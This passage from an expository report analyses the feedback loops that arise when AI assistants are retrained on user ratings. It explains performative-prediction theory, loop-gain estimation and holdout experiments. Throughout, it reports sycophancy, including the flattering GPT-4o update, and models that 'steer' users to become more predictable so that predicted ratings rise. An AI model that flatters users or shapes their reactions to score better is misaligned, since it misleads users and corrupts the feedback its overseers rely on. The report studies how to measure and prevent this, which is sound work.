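A company can also use its own log to estimate how much a different audience would change its model. Törnberg and colleagues recommend testing updates against alternative mixes of users. The company could train one copy of a small model on ratings mostly from one group and a second copy on ratings mostly from another, then compare their answers to new prompts. It should also train two copies on the same mix to measure how much they differ by chance. If the copies trained on different mixes disagree no more than those trained on the same mix, a shift in the audience is unlikely to change the model much, at least between the groups tested.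 The test needs several training runs, and a small model may respond differently from the one the company deploys. It also can't measure how far the current audience differs from the public.

To measure the drift itself, the company needs its rivals' answers as well as its own. It could give all the models the same prompts after every release and save the results. If the answers grow further apart, the company can compare each model's answers with its earlier ones to see which model changed. This takes little work, but it can't identify the cause, because companies also change their models' style and rules deliberately. To find out whether the differences matter to users, the company would have to show both models' answers, without names, to a random sample of the public that includes its rivals' customers. If its own users prefer its answers and everyone else prefers the rival's, the assistant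 has come to suit its own users better than the public.

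## Judging whether repeated retraining will settle

When a company repeatedly retrains its assistant on users' reactions, each version may differ less from the last, until retraining no longer changes anything. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions that guarantee this. Language models break several of these conditions, and a model that has stopped changing may still serve its users badly. The evidence consists of theorems and two simulations with credit data.

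### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe the loop with a map from each model a company could deploy to the data that would result, including who would use the model and how they would react. The company sees only the data from models it has deployed. In *repeated risk minimization*, their idealized version of retraining, the company finds the model with the lowest average loss (a measure of how far a prediction is from the outcome) on the current data, deploys it, collects new data and repeats.

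A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data that results from deploying it. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The coin might land heads 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, with each extra percentage point in the forecast adding 0.2 points to the chance of heads.

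| Forecast of heads | Actual heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The 75 percent forecast comes true, so retraining doesn't change it. The 83.3 percent forecast is too high, yet its average error is lower because it makes the coin more lopsided, which makes the flips easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error this way *steering*, as opposed to learning. An "optimal" model is therefore not necessarily good for users, since a company could also predict its users' ratings more accurately by making the users more predictable.

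A company can test whether its model is stable by training a new model on the current data and checking whether the new one does better than the old one on that data. It can't test for optimality this way, because the data don't show how people would react to a model they have never used.

### When retraining must converge

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem relies on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. If one pictures the loss as a bowl with the best model at the bottom, a larger γ means a steeper bowl. Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the bowl can change when a data point changes by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

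ε < γ/β

If two models are a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the two bowls differ by at most βε*d*. Each bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so their lowest points, which are the two retrained models, are at most βε*d*/γ apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, all starting points lead to the same model. The factor is an upper limit on the loop gain. For a model that predicts one average with squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition reduces to a gain below 1 in size.

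If the loss is not shaped like a steep bowl, even a tiny influence on the data can prevent convergence. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the model is a single number between −1 and 1, and the loss is a straight line, so the best model is always −1 or 1. Deploying any positive number produces data for which −1 is best, and deploying −1 produces data for which 1 is best, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

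A loop that breaks the condition may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender retraining its model on 18,357 credit records, where applicants could change three of ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to converge when they reacted strongly. A variant that made only a small update each round also converged under weak reactions, although none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that variant.

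### When no single model is stable

Some reactions to predictions change suddenly at a cutoff instead of gradually. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In an extreme version, every student below 50 percent gets help and graduates, and every student above it gets none and drops out. A model retrained on the latest data will alternate between predicting graduation probabilities of 0 and 1, and no single prediction is stable. Coding assistants contain similar cutoffs, such as the score below which Copilot's extension did not request a suggestion.

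Training on all the data so far, instead of only the latest, makes this loop settle. Starting at 0, the predictions run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. If a company uses a standard method of learning from a stream of data and then picks at random among all the models it has produced, the mixture becomes stable over time, meaning that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data from that mixture. The result holds however people react, even if they react to earlier models.

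An assistant company would pay for this stability by continuing to serve old versions, including ones it would rather retire. The number of versions is another obstacle. In a later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo call the usual assumption of weak influence "patently false in practice" and ask how many deployments a company needs without it. Their answer grows roughly as

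number of parameters × log(1/tolerated error)

The paper also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. With ten adjustable settings and a tolerated error of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, ignoring constant factors. The paper notes that a large platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. The result could be useful for tuning a handful of settings, but not for the billions of parameters in a language model.

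### What Hardt's model settles on

Hardt gets more specific predictions from the linear setup behind the loop gain. For each kind of prompt, the average outcome is now *as* + *bf*, where *a* is the strength of the stable signal *s*, and *b* is the strength of the feedback from the deployed model's prediction *f*. The company trains the next model to minimize squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, known as regularization. Apart from a constant, a prediction *p* for one kind of prompt then costs

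(*p* − average outcome)² + δ*p*²

where δ sets the size of the penalty. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where *p* equals the average outcome divided by 1 + δ. Putting in the average outcome gives the update from round *t* to the next:

*f*(*t*+1) = (*as* + *bf*(*t*)) / (1 + δ)

The gain is *b*/(1 + δ), and the level that reproduces itself is *as*/(1 + δ − *b*). With *a* and *s* both equal to 1 and a first model that predicts 0, three loops develop as follows:

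| Round | *b* = 0.8, δ = 0 | *b* = 1.2, δ = 0 | *b* = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 26.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 186.7 | 3.3 |
| Limit | 5 | none | 3.3 |

At *b* = 0.8, the model settles at five times the stable signal. At *b* = 1.2, it diverges unless δ is greater than 0.2, which brings the gain below 1. The diverging loop still has a stable point at −5, because 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5. Retraining moves other models away from that point, but if the company deployed exactly that model, retraining would produce it again, even though it rates everything good as bad.

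Hardt is optimistic about what retraining finds. If clicks on a platform depend 10 percent on an item's quality (*a* = 0.1) and 90 percent on how the model ranks it (*b* = 0.9), retraining settles on scores that match quality. The first model's influence takes 22 rounds to shrink by nine tenths, or about two years at Meta's pace. The result also requires the feedback to be equally strong for every item. If *b* is 0.95 instead of 0.9 for some items, they end up with twice the score of equally good ones.

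Feedback is unlikely to be equally strong for all of an assistant's traits. Suppose warmth and accuracy both have a stable signal of 1, but the feedback is 0.8 for warmth and 0.2 for accuracy. The loop settles with warmth at 5 and accuracy at 1.25, so the model gives warmth four times the weight of accuracy although users benefit equally from both. If accuracy mattered three times as much as warmth, it would still settle at only 3.75, below warmth. Hardt's own analysis of unequal feedback therefore implies that retraining can change the ranking of alternatives, although he concludes that it preserves the ranking and changes only the absolute scores.

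A company that cares only about rankings can rescale the model's predictions to the same overall size after every round. Hardt also proves that the predictions then converge to the direction of the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback is. A reward model that only has to pick the best of several answers comes close to this case. But the proof for unequal feedback requires that the feedback not change the signal's direction, and the feedback does change it in the example of warmth and accuracy.

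### Estimating the limit from three rounds

Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to estimate the strength of the feedback and the limit, even if the loop is far from settling. Suppose unearned praise appears in 10, then 14, then 16.8 percent of answers from three successive versions of an assistant. The share rises by 4 points and then by 2.8, so the gain, which is the ratio of one change to the previous one, is 2.8/4, or 0.7. If that ratio holds, the remaining changes add up to about 6.5 points, and the share settles near 23.3 percent.

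This works only if outside conditions hold still. The rule has an outside part, which doesn't depend on the model, and the estimate assumes that this part was the same in both steps. If it changed, the same three readings fit very different loops:

| Gain | Outside part, first step | Outside part, second step | Limit if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 16.8 | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 19.6% |
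| 0.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 23.3% |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 42.0% |

The first row has no loop, only an outside trend. In the last row, a slight outside improvement hides a much stronger loop. We cannot tell from the readings which row is right.

Measurement error causes almost as much trouble. If the middle reading were 14.5 percent instead of 14, the estimated limit would be 19 percent, and if it were 13.5, the limit would be 71 percent. Measuring a share of 14 percent to within half a percentage point takes about 18,500 graded answers per version. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which includes self-evolving language models among its cases, adds that uncertainty carries over between versions, because a chance error in one model alters the data for the next. A margin of error calculated separately for each version will therefore be too small.

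The estimates also depend on the scale used. Hardt proves that the update rule is exact on the log-odds scale when a model is trained with the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes and people's reactions are linear in the log-odds. On that scale, the three readings give a gain of 0.56 and a limit of 21 percent. A fourth reading would hardly help determine which scale is right, because the two predictions for it are so close, at 18.8 and 18.6 percent.

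### Mixing real and generated text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. In each round, a fraction λ of the training data comes from the current model, and the rest is real text from a fixed source. With unlimited data and perfect training, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the real text by λ. If only 10 percent of the data is real text, 22 rounds remove nine tenths of the gap.

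The gap still disappears if the share of real text shrinks towards zero slowly enough, for example from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. If the share shrinks too fast, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the gap remains forever.

Companies that keep all their old data progress much more slowly. If every round adds one part real text and nine parts generated text to a growing pool, halving the gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Old data slow the loop down, which helps when it swings back and forth, as in Farina and Perdomo's school example, but not when it is moving gradually towards a good target. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) also describes cases in which using data from earlier deployments speeds up convergence.

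These results have two limits when applied to an assistant. They assume unlimited data, which removes the sampling errors that cause model collapse, so a model trained entirely on its own output stays as it is. They also require the real text to be independent of the model, which excludes new ratings from the assistant's own users.

### Outside change and slow reactions

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to include drift that the model doesn't cause. A fraction α of the data comes from a source the model doesn't influence, which multiplies the upper limit on the gain by 1 − α. If α is 40 percent, a limit of 1.5 falls to 0.9, so the loop must converge as long as that source doesn't change.

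If the source changes, the stable model moves too, and each retraining moves the company's model toward where the stable model was a round ago. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total error from this lag depends on how far the stable model moves and grows as the gain approaches 1. If the stable model moves one unit per round in the same direction, the company's model ends up two units behind at a gain of 0.5 and ten units behind at 0.9. Retraining handles slow drift well but handles unpredictable swings in conditions poorly.

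The original theory also assumes that people have no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the data depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. They found conditions under which retraining still converges, and their framework covers groups that respond at different speeds.

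Slow reactions can make a dangerous loop look safe. Suppose users' full reaction would produce feedback of 0.8, but they move only a quarter of the way towards it each round. In Hardt's linear setup, the model still settles at five times the stable signal, but its distance from that level shrinks by 5 percent a round, instead of the 20 percent it would shrink if users reacted fully at once. If the full feedback is 1.2, the model never settles, and its distance from equilibrium grows by 5 percent a round. A one-round test would catch only a quarter of the reaction, so it would estimate the feedback at 0.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, and both loops would look harmless. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's views of warm and cold assistants kept changing for weeks.

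### Testing the assumptions on language models

A language model's loss is not bowl-shaped in its parameters, because very different parameter settings can give equally good predictions. Many common losses are bowl-shaped in the predictions, however, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) measures the distance between models' predictions instead of their parameters. The paper proves that retraining converges to a single set of predictions if people react weakly enough to the model's predictions.

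If the network can't fit the data exactly, the theorem guarantees only that retraining gets close to the stable predictions, and how close depends on how well the network can fit. This version of the theorem covers squared error, not the loss that language models normally use to predict the next word. The test used a small network, with six hidden units, to predict loan defaults while simulated applicants changed some of their features. Retraining converged where the theory predicted it would. This shows that retraining can converge even with a complicated loss, but it is weak evidence of how an assistant would behave.

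Real training also falls short of the perfect retraining the theory assumes. Companies have limited data, and Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for that case requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. If the sensitivity times the tolerated error is 0.1, data with 20 features would need roughly 10²⁰ examples per round. Farina and Perdomo's guarantees for mixtures need far fewer examples, but they assume a convex loss.

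Because a model uses the same parameters for everything, changing one trait can also change another. Suppose warmth and flattery each have feedback of 0.7, and each also feeds into the other at 0.4. Either trait would settle on its own, but when both rise together the gain is 1.1, so they keep growing with each retraining. Hardt's theory covers such links, but estimating them takes more versions of the model, at least four for two traits and twelve for ten. Meta would need about a year to release twelve versions, and the links would have to stay the same throughout.

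Repeated retraining probably won't settle in practice, because companies keep changing how they train. OpenAI changed several parts of its process at once in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so nobody could have predicted the result from a gain (the factor by which a difference between models grows or shrinks each round) estimated on earlier versions. Hardt gives a weaker guarantee for changing conditions. If the gain stays below some fixed level under 1 in every round, the influence of the first model fades, although the model may never settle. This can take longer than a company plans ahead. At a gain of 0.95, eight rounds remove only a third of the original influence, so a forecast for the next few versions is more useful than the eventual limit.

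Hardt's rule also doesn't quite match assistants trained with reward models. The rule describes a model that predicts average outcomes, which is roughly what a reward model does when it predicts ratings, but the assistant learns to write whatever scores highest. If two styles have nearly equal scores, a small change in ratings can switch which one the assistant learns, and such sudden switches can keep a loop from settling.

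Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which makes such switches more gradual. In the linear rule, a penalty that pulls towards a fixed reference reduces the gain exactly as Hardt's does. But if the reference is the previous version, the gain becomes

(*b* + δ) / (1 + δ)

This is above 1 whenever *b* is above 1. With *b* = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, it is 1.13 instead of 0.8, so the penalty slows the runaway loop but doesn't stop it.

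The most serious problem is that Hardt's results require every kind of prompt to stay in the data. In the earlier example based on Hashimoto and colleagues' work, users who wanted long answers left until the assistant gave almost nothing but short ones. Once only users who want short answers remain, an assistant that gives only short answers is performatively stable and has an average error of zero. It would pass the stability test because the users who wanted long answers are no longer in the data.

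In theory, even a tiny remaining group would prevent this if the model can recognize the group's prompts. In practice, a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million will be missing from a training set of 100,000 about nine times out of ten. Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem suggests that problems start well before a group becomes that rare. Their limit on the gain rises with the square root of the factor by which any kind of example can become rarer, so if health questions could fall to a hundredth of their original share, the limit would be ten times as high. Refusals and filters can break this requirement even when users keep asking, because it applies to the share that reaches training.

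### Which results carry over

The negative results still hold as theorems, because one counterexample refutes a general claim. A model can settle without being good, unequal feedback can reverse a ranking, and some reactions to deployed models leave no single model stable. Using a bigger model or a different loss does not make it safe to assume that a settled model is good, that a ranking is correct, or that a stable model exists.

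The convergence theorems apply only to simpler parts of a system, such as a small model that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. Even for such a model, the company would have to check that reactions to it are gradual and weak enough for the theorems to hold, and that no kind of case drops out of the data, as can happen when a filter hides some suggestions.

For the assistant as a whole, Hardt's formulas give good reasons to measure feedback separately for each trait, to look for links between traits, and to worry most about traits with a gain near 1. A gain of 0.7 estimated from three releases is a reason to run an experiment, but it shouldn't be treated as a forecast of where the assistant will end up.

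The numerical thresholds don't carry over to commercial assistants. Nobody can calculate γ/β for one in a way that would certify its loop as safe, and the bounds on the number of examples and deployments are far too large to use. Once some users or prompts have disappeared, a company also can't rely on Hardt's result that the mix of prompts doesn't matter. If successive versions stop changing, the company should check whether any group's share of the training data has shrunk before concluding that the loop has settled on a good outcome.

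## Measuring the loop with holdout groups

To separate the loop's effect from everything else that changes between releases, a company needs to compare two groups of users who have different models over the same weeks, so that exams, news and rivals' releases affect both groups alike. The group that stays on the older model is the holdout group. Companies already do something similar in A/B tests, where they give a random group of users a new model and compare their ratings and retention with other users'.

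### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the loop

An A/B test shows how people react to two models, usually over a short period, but the loop gain depends on what the next model learns from those reactions. After an ordinary test, the company pools both groups' data to train one model, so nobody can compare the models that each group's data would have produced separately. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A better test could have caught the flattery, but it still wouldn't have shown how much of it the next version would learn from those ratings.

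If the company retrains during the test, pooling the groups' data distorts even the simple comparison. An A/B test assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people get. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, points out that pooled training breaks this assumption because one group's behavior changes the model that the other group uses. He argues that pooling is still widespread because a single database is simpler to run and gives every model more data.

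In Jeunen's simulation, several recommendation methods repeatedly chose among 11 items with unknown click rates. When they learned from pooled data, methods that always picked the item that currently looked best did very well, because they could learn from other methods' experiments without trying uncertain items themselves. When each method learned only from its own data, a method that deliberately tried uncertain items did better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves for a class of such methods that pooling makes the worse method look better when it explores too little, but not when it explores too much. A coding assistant that withholds every doubtful suggestion could look good in a pooled test for the same reason.

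In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) analyzed a production test in which a large recommender system promoted recently published content in some countries. People in other countries also watched more of this content, especially where their viewing overlapped with that of the test countries. This is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues don't treat it as rigorous proof. They argue that a test comparing two models should preserve each model's loop with its own users and break the loop between the models.

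### The loop-gain experiment

To measure the gain, the company has to carry the test through to the next round of training:

1. Choose two models that differ mainly in the trait of interest, and freeze both for the length of the test.
2. Assign users to them at random, in groups of equal size. Anyone left over stays outside the experiment.
3. Keep the two logs apart, along with anything that learns from them, such as reward models and filters.
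4. Train one successor on each log, with the same recipe and the same number of examples.
5. Give both successors the same fixed prompts and compare their answers.

The groups should be equal in size because a model trained on less data usually performs worse. Brennan and colleagues warn that this drop in performance can differ between the two models and bias the comparison, particularly when one group is much smaller. But the company should not balance the two logs by topic or type of user. If one model drives away people who dislike flattery, their absence is part of the effect the company is trying to measure.

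If the trait is agreeing with users' mistakes, each fixed prompt contains a false claim, and the company counts how often each model agrees with it.

| Agrees with the user's error | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the group used | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Successor trained on the group's log | 21% | 28% | 7 points |

Seven of the 10 points carried over to the successor, so the estimated loop gain is 0.7. Both rows fit the rule that a successor's rate is 7 points plus 0.7 times its predecessor's. Under this rule, a rate of about 23.3 percent stays the same from round to round. If something else pushed the rate up by one point every round, the rate would settle about 3.3 points above that level, because 1/(1 − 0.7) is about 3.3.

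If a change in the outside world had added three points to both successors, they would have scored 24 and 31 percent, and the gap would still have been seven points. A company that followed only the second model would have seen its rate go from 30 to 31 percent and learned almost nothing about the loop. Hardt proves that comparing the two copies works in his linear setup even when the environment drifts from round to round, provided that both copies face the same drift.

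The result depends on which model each successor is trained from. If both start from the same earlier model, the gap between them measures only the influence that passes through the data. If each starts from the model its group used, the successor also inherits some of that model's behavior directly. A shared starting model is better for studying users' influence. If the company normally trains each release on top of the last, separate starting models are better for forecasting. The company could run both versions.

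The comparison is also cleaner if the two models differ in only one trait. If the second model is warmer as well as more agreeable, its users may reward the warmth, and the successor may become more agreeable as a side effect. An ordinary old model and new model will differ in dozens of ways, so it is better to make both versions from the same model and change the trait through standing instructions or a little extra training. The change should be about as large as the accidental shifts the company worries about, since a much larger change might produce a different gain.

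### Why one successor per group is not enough

Two successors can differ by chance even if their groups used identical models. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) simulated a video site with 1.28 million users, divided them into two groups with identical settings, and trained each group's models on its own log. A standard test should find a significant difference in about 5 percent of such experiments, but it did so in 60 to 94 percent, depending on the measure.

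The standard test treats users as independent, but everyone in a group shares one trained model. If that model happens to recommend slightly too many short videos, all its users see too many, and adding more users doesn't average the error away. In a related simulation comparing two different settings, the results for the share of short videos varied 15 times as much across repeated experiments as the usual formula implied.

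The company therefore has to train several successors per group. Repeating the training on the same log measures only the variation from the training process. Training each successor on data from a different random subset of the group's users also captures chance differences between users. Suppose the successors within each group have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the group averages are 21 and 28 percent as before.

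| Successors per group | Plausible range for the gain | Final effect of a one-point push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 to 1.25 | 1.2 points to unlimited |
| 5 | 0.41 to 0.99 | 1.7 to about 100 points |
| 20 | 0.57 to 0.83 | 2.3 to 5.9 points |

These are 95 percent ranges, and the first row assumes that the company already knows the 2-point figure from other runs. With one successor per group, the company can't tell whether the effect fades or grows. Twenty per group give a useful answer, but few companies would train 40 copies of their largest model. They could use smaller models or give each copy only a short period of extra training, but the gain might then differ from that of the full system. The fixed prompts also add error, so there should be thousands of them.

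The company can also run the loop for longer by giving each successor to its own group, collecting another log and training again, so that two separate lines of models develop. After five rounds, a 10-point gap would shrink to 1.7 points at a gain of 0.7 and grow to 16 at a gain of 1.1. Those outcomes are much easier to tell apart than the 7 and 11 points expected after one round, although random variation also accumulates with each round.

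### Using both logs without mixing their effects

Separate logs leave each model with less data. Si's alternative, weighted training, trains both models on the pooled log but gives more weight to examples that are more likely to have come from the model's own group. A classifier first estimates the probability that each example came from group 1. If the groups are the same size, an example with a probability of 60 percent gets a weight of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, in training group 1's model and 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, in training group 2's. Si proved that if the probabilities are accurate, the weighted pool matches the data from the group whose model is being trained.

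He used a simulation to compare four ways of handling training during an A/B test. The figures below are estimates of the effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points.

| Training during the test | Average error | Spread between repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| On pooled logs | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| None, both models frozen | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| On separate logs | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| On weighted pooled logs | 0.2 | 0.4 |

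When only 20 percent of users were in the treatment group, the average error with separate logs grew to −1.9, about as bad as with pooling. Weighting worked well in both cases, but on this measure it still showed a difference between identical groups 45 percent of the time.

Weighting will probably help less with an assistant. Si's basic version assumes that a user's reaction depends only on the recommended item, not on the user's group. Someone who has spent a month with a flattering assistant may rate the same answer differently from someone who hasn't, so the classifier would also need the rating as an input. If the two models have recognizably different styles, the classifier can identify the source of almost every example from the text. The weights then approach 2 for a group's own examples and 0 for the other group's, which is the same as keeping the logs separate.

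*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tried a different compromise in live online advertising. It kept examples from the other model's log only if the model in training would have made a similar choice. The experiment first gave all the traffic to one model for two days and trained it only on its own data, to provide a reference for judging which method distorted training least. This reference model's cost per click was later 19.6 units of local currency. The cost was about 10 for versions trained on pooled and on separate logs, and 20.0 for the better of two filtered versions. But the final comparison covered one advertiser for three days, and the margins of error overlap, so the result is only suggestive.

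The loop-gain experiment is less sensitive to small logs, because the shortage affects both successors. It can still give the wrong gain if the company normally trains on ten times as much data, since more feedback may move a model further. In Törnberg and colleagues' laboratory experiments, copies of a model grew further apart when more simulated users rated each question. A company can check for this by training some pairs on half of each log. If the gap within those pairs is clearly smaller, the full-scale gain is probably higher than the experiment shows.

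For companies that can't separate their logs at all, Li and colleagues suggest a cruder check in which they increase the apparent winner's share of users in stages. If the average outcome across all users gets worse as that share grows, pooling the logs has probably reversed the comparison. For an assistant, the outcome would have to be more trustworthy than thumbs-up ratings, which flattery could raise at every stage.

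### Testing whether users have changed

The loop-gain experiment measures how much of a trait comes back, but not whether users have changed. People may approve of flattering answers only while they are getting them, or they may come to expect flattery from any assistant. If their expectations last, changing the model won't immediately undo the effect on their ratings.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's advertising team tested whether showing people more or worse ads made them less likely to click on ads in future. The team first showed two groups the same ads to check that the groups started out alike. It then showed them different ads, usually for about three months, before showing both groups the same ads again. Any difference in clicking during this final stage, called the *post-period*, had to come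 from what people had seen earlier.

A company testing an assistant might give one group a flattering model and the other a frank one for three months, then give both groups the frank model for two weeks. If the first group approved of 78 percent of the frank model's answers in those two weeks and the second approved of 82 percent, the 4-point difference would be a lasting effect of the earlier models. The two groups might ask different questions by then, so the company should also have both rate the same anchor set.

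The main drawback is that the results come only at the end. To follow the change as it happens, Hohnhold and colleagues added a comparison group, drawn anew each day from people who normally saw the old ads. That day, this group and the long-term group saw the same new ads, but only the long-term group had been seeing them for weeks. People's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. A company could likewise give a flattering assistant to a new random sample of users each day and compare their ratings with those of people who have used it for a month.

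The long-term studies led Google to show about half as many ads on its mobile search pages over two years, although short tests had suggested that more ads meant more money. The change was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen before. This is evidence from a deployed product that a system can change how its users respond later, though clicking on ads is a much simpler reaction than judging an answer.

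### Duration

A test that ends too early can measure a temporary reaction. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe how people may use something more at first because it is new, or more later as they get used to it. Kirk and colleagues found a large early preference for warm assistants that mostly faded within a month, so the loop would look stronger in a log from the first week than in one from the fourth.

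Long tests need a parallel group because people change even if the model doesn't. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days, some using personalized versions and others an ordinary one. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization. Without the group using the ordinary version, the researchers could easily have attributed those changes to personalization.

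The right study length also depends on the retraining schedule. Meta's releases were about five weeks apart, long enough for users to react before the next one. Cursor can release a new Composer every five hours, so a three-month study would cover more than 400 rounds. A company that releases this often could keep two lines of models running, each learning only from its own users, and measure the gap between them daily or weekly. A frozen holdout would soon be hundreds of versions behind, so comparing against it would measure the total effect of all the updates instead of the gain.

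### Keeping the groups comparable

People don't always stay in the group the company put them in. Someone may use one account at home and another at work, and colleagues may share an account or copy each other's prompts. If a tenth of each log reflects the other group's model, the gap between the successors shrinks by a fifth, from 7 points to 5.6, and the estimated gain falls to 0.56. Linking the same person's accounts reduces this problem. Assigning whole workplaces to one model also helps, but it makes the estimate less precise because colleagues resemble each other. The company should analyze people by their original assignment even if they later switch, since those who switch are not a random sample.

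The company needs to randomly assign new users to a group on the day they join. If it freezes the holdout group's membership instead, that group will gradually become one of long-time users, while the other group keeps gaining new ones. Even with random assignment, the gap between the two groups can't show how a model's reputation affects who signs up, because new users join both groups in equal numbers.

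Some reactions appear only after a full release. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a redesign of thumbnail images at the gaming platform Roblox. Tests before launch found no significant effect, but later analyses found an improvement, perhaps because creators had adapted their images to the new design. Similarly, people may write guides and build tools for a new assistant only once everyone has it. A holdout experiment may therefore underestimate the gain from fully releasing a model.

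If users leave one group at a higher rate than the other, that dropout is part of the loop when the company trains the successor models. But it can bias a comparison of users, particularly in the post-period, which includes only users who stayed. The company should compare the ratings that the remaining users in each group gave before the experiment. If those ratings already differed, dropout may explain some of the later difference.

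Detecting dropout itself takes large groups. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two retention rates *p* and *q*, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the approximate size is:

users per group = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Distinguishing 40 percent retention from 41 percent requires about 38,000 users in each group. Detecting a two-point difference requires about 9,500 per group, and a half-point difference about 150,000. If the rest of the users form a much larger comparison group, a holdout of about 19,000 is enough to detect the one-point difference.

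Training may need more people than that. If 38,000 users each send 20 requests a month and rate 1 percent of the answers, they produce only 7,600 ratings a month. Split among five successors, each would get about 1,500.

### Leaving people on a worse model

A holdout group may spend months with a model that makes more mistakes or gives worse advice. The usual defense is that nobody knows in advance which model is better, and Google's experience with ads shows that the answer can change over time. That defense fails once there is good evidence that one model is harmful. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and it would have been wrong to leave some users on it for three months to get a better measurement.

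The company can limit the harm by deciding before the experiment starts how long it can run and what would end it early. Both groups should get urgent safety fixes, even if these make the two models more alike and the estimate less clear. People should be able to leave the experiment, and the company can exclude minors or conversations about medical emergencies. It can also test a milder difference between the models, such as answer length. But feedback can be stronger for some traits than for others, so a gain measured for length doesn't show what would happen with flattery.

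### Learning from staggered releases and outages

Companies often release a model to some countries or customers before others, and those still waiting serve as a temporary holdout group. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the staggered introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents and found that access raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average. They measured the effect on workers, not on later training data, but a company can also use a staggered release to study the feedback loop.

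Suppose a new model reaches country B a month before country A, and it agrees with users' errors 10 percentage points more often than the old one. A successor trained on B's log from before the release agrees with errors one point more often than a successor trained on A's. With logs taken a month later, the difference is six points. The release appears to have added five of those points, which divided by the original 10 gives a gain of about 0.5. This estimate assumes that the two countries would have changed in the same way without the release, which is doubtful if the company chose B because usage there was growing faster. Repeating the comparison over several earlier months would show whether the two countries had been changing in the same way.

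An outage works somewhat like a short post-period because everyone is temporarily without the assistant. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when the support agents' system failed, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, so they had apparently learned something that lasted. An outage at a consumer assistant could show whether people return with different requests, but many will have used a rival in the meantime, and a few hours is too short to produce a useful training set. Temporarily returning to an older model is more informative because it gives former users of both versions the same model.

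### What an outside auditor could ask for

An auditor can learn a lot without reading anyone's conversations. Most usefully, the auditor can request access to the successor models under neutral labels and test them with prompts the company hasn't seen. The company should also provide the two original models, since the gain can't be calculated from the successors alone.

The auditor also needs a short record of how the company ran the experiment: how it assigned users, how many users left each group, what data the two groups shared, and how many successors it trained. The record should include every run, because a company that trained ten pairs could otherwise show only the pair with the smallest gap. It should also include results for successors trained on data from two groups that used the same model. If those successors' answers differ by 6 points, a 7-point gap between the experimental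 groups is weak evidence of a loop.

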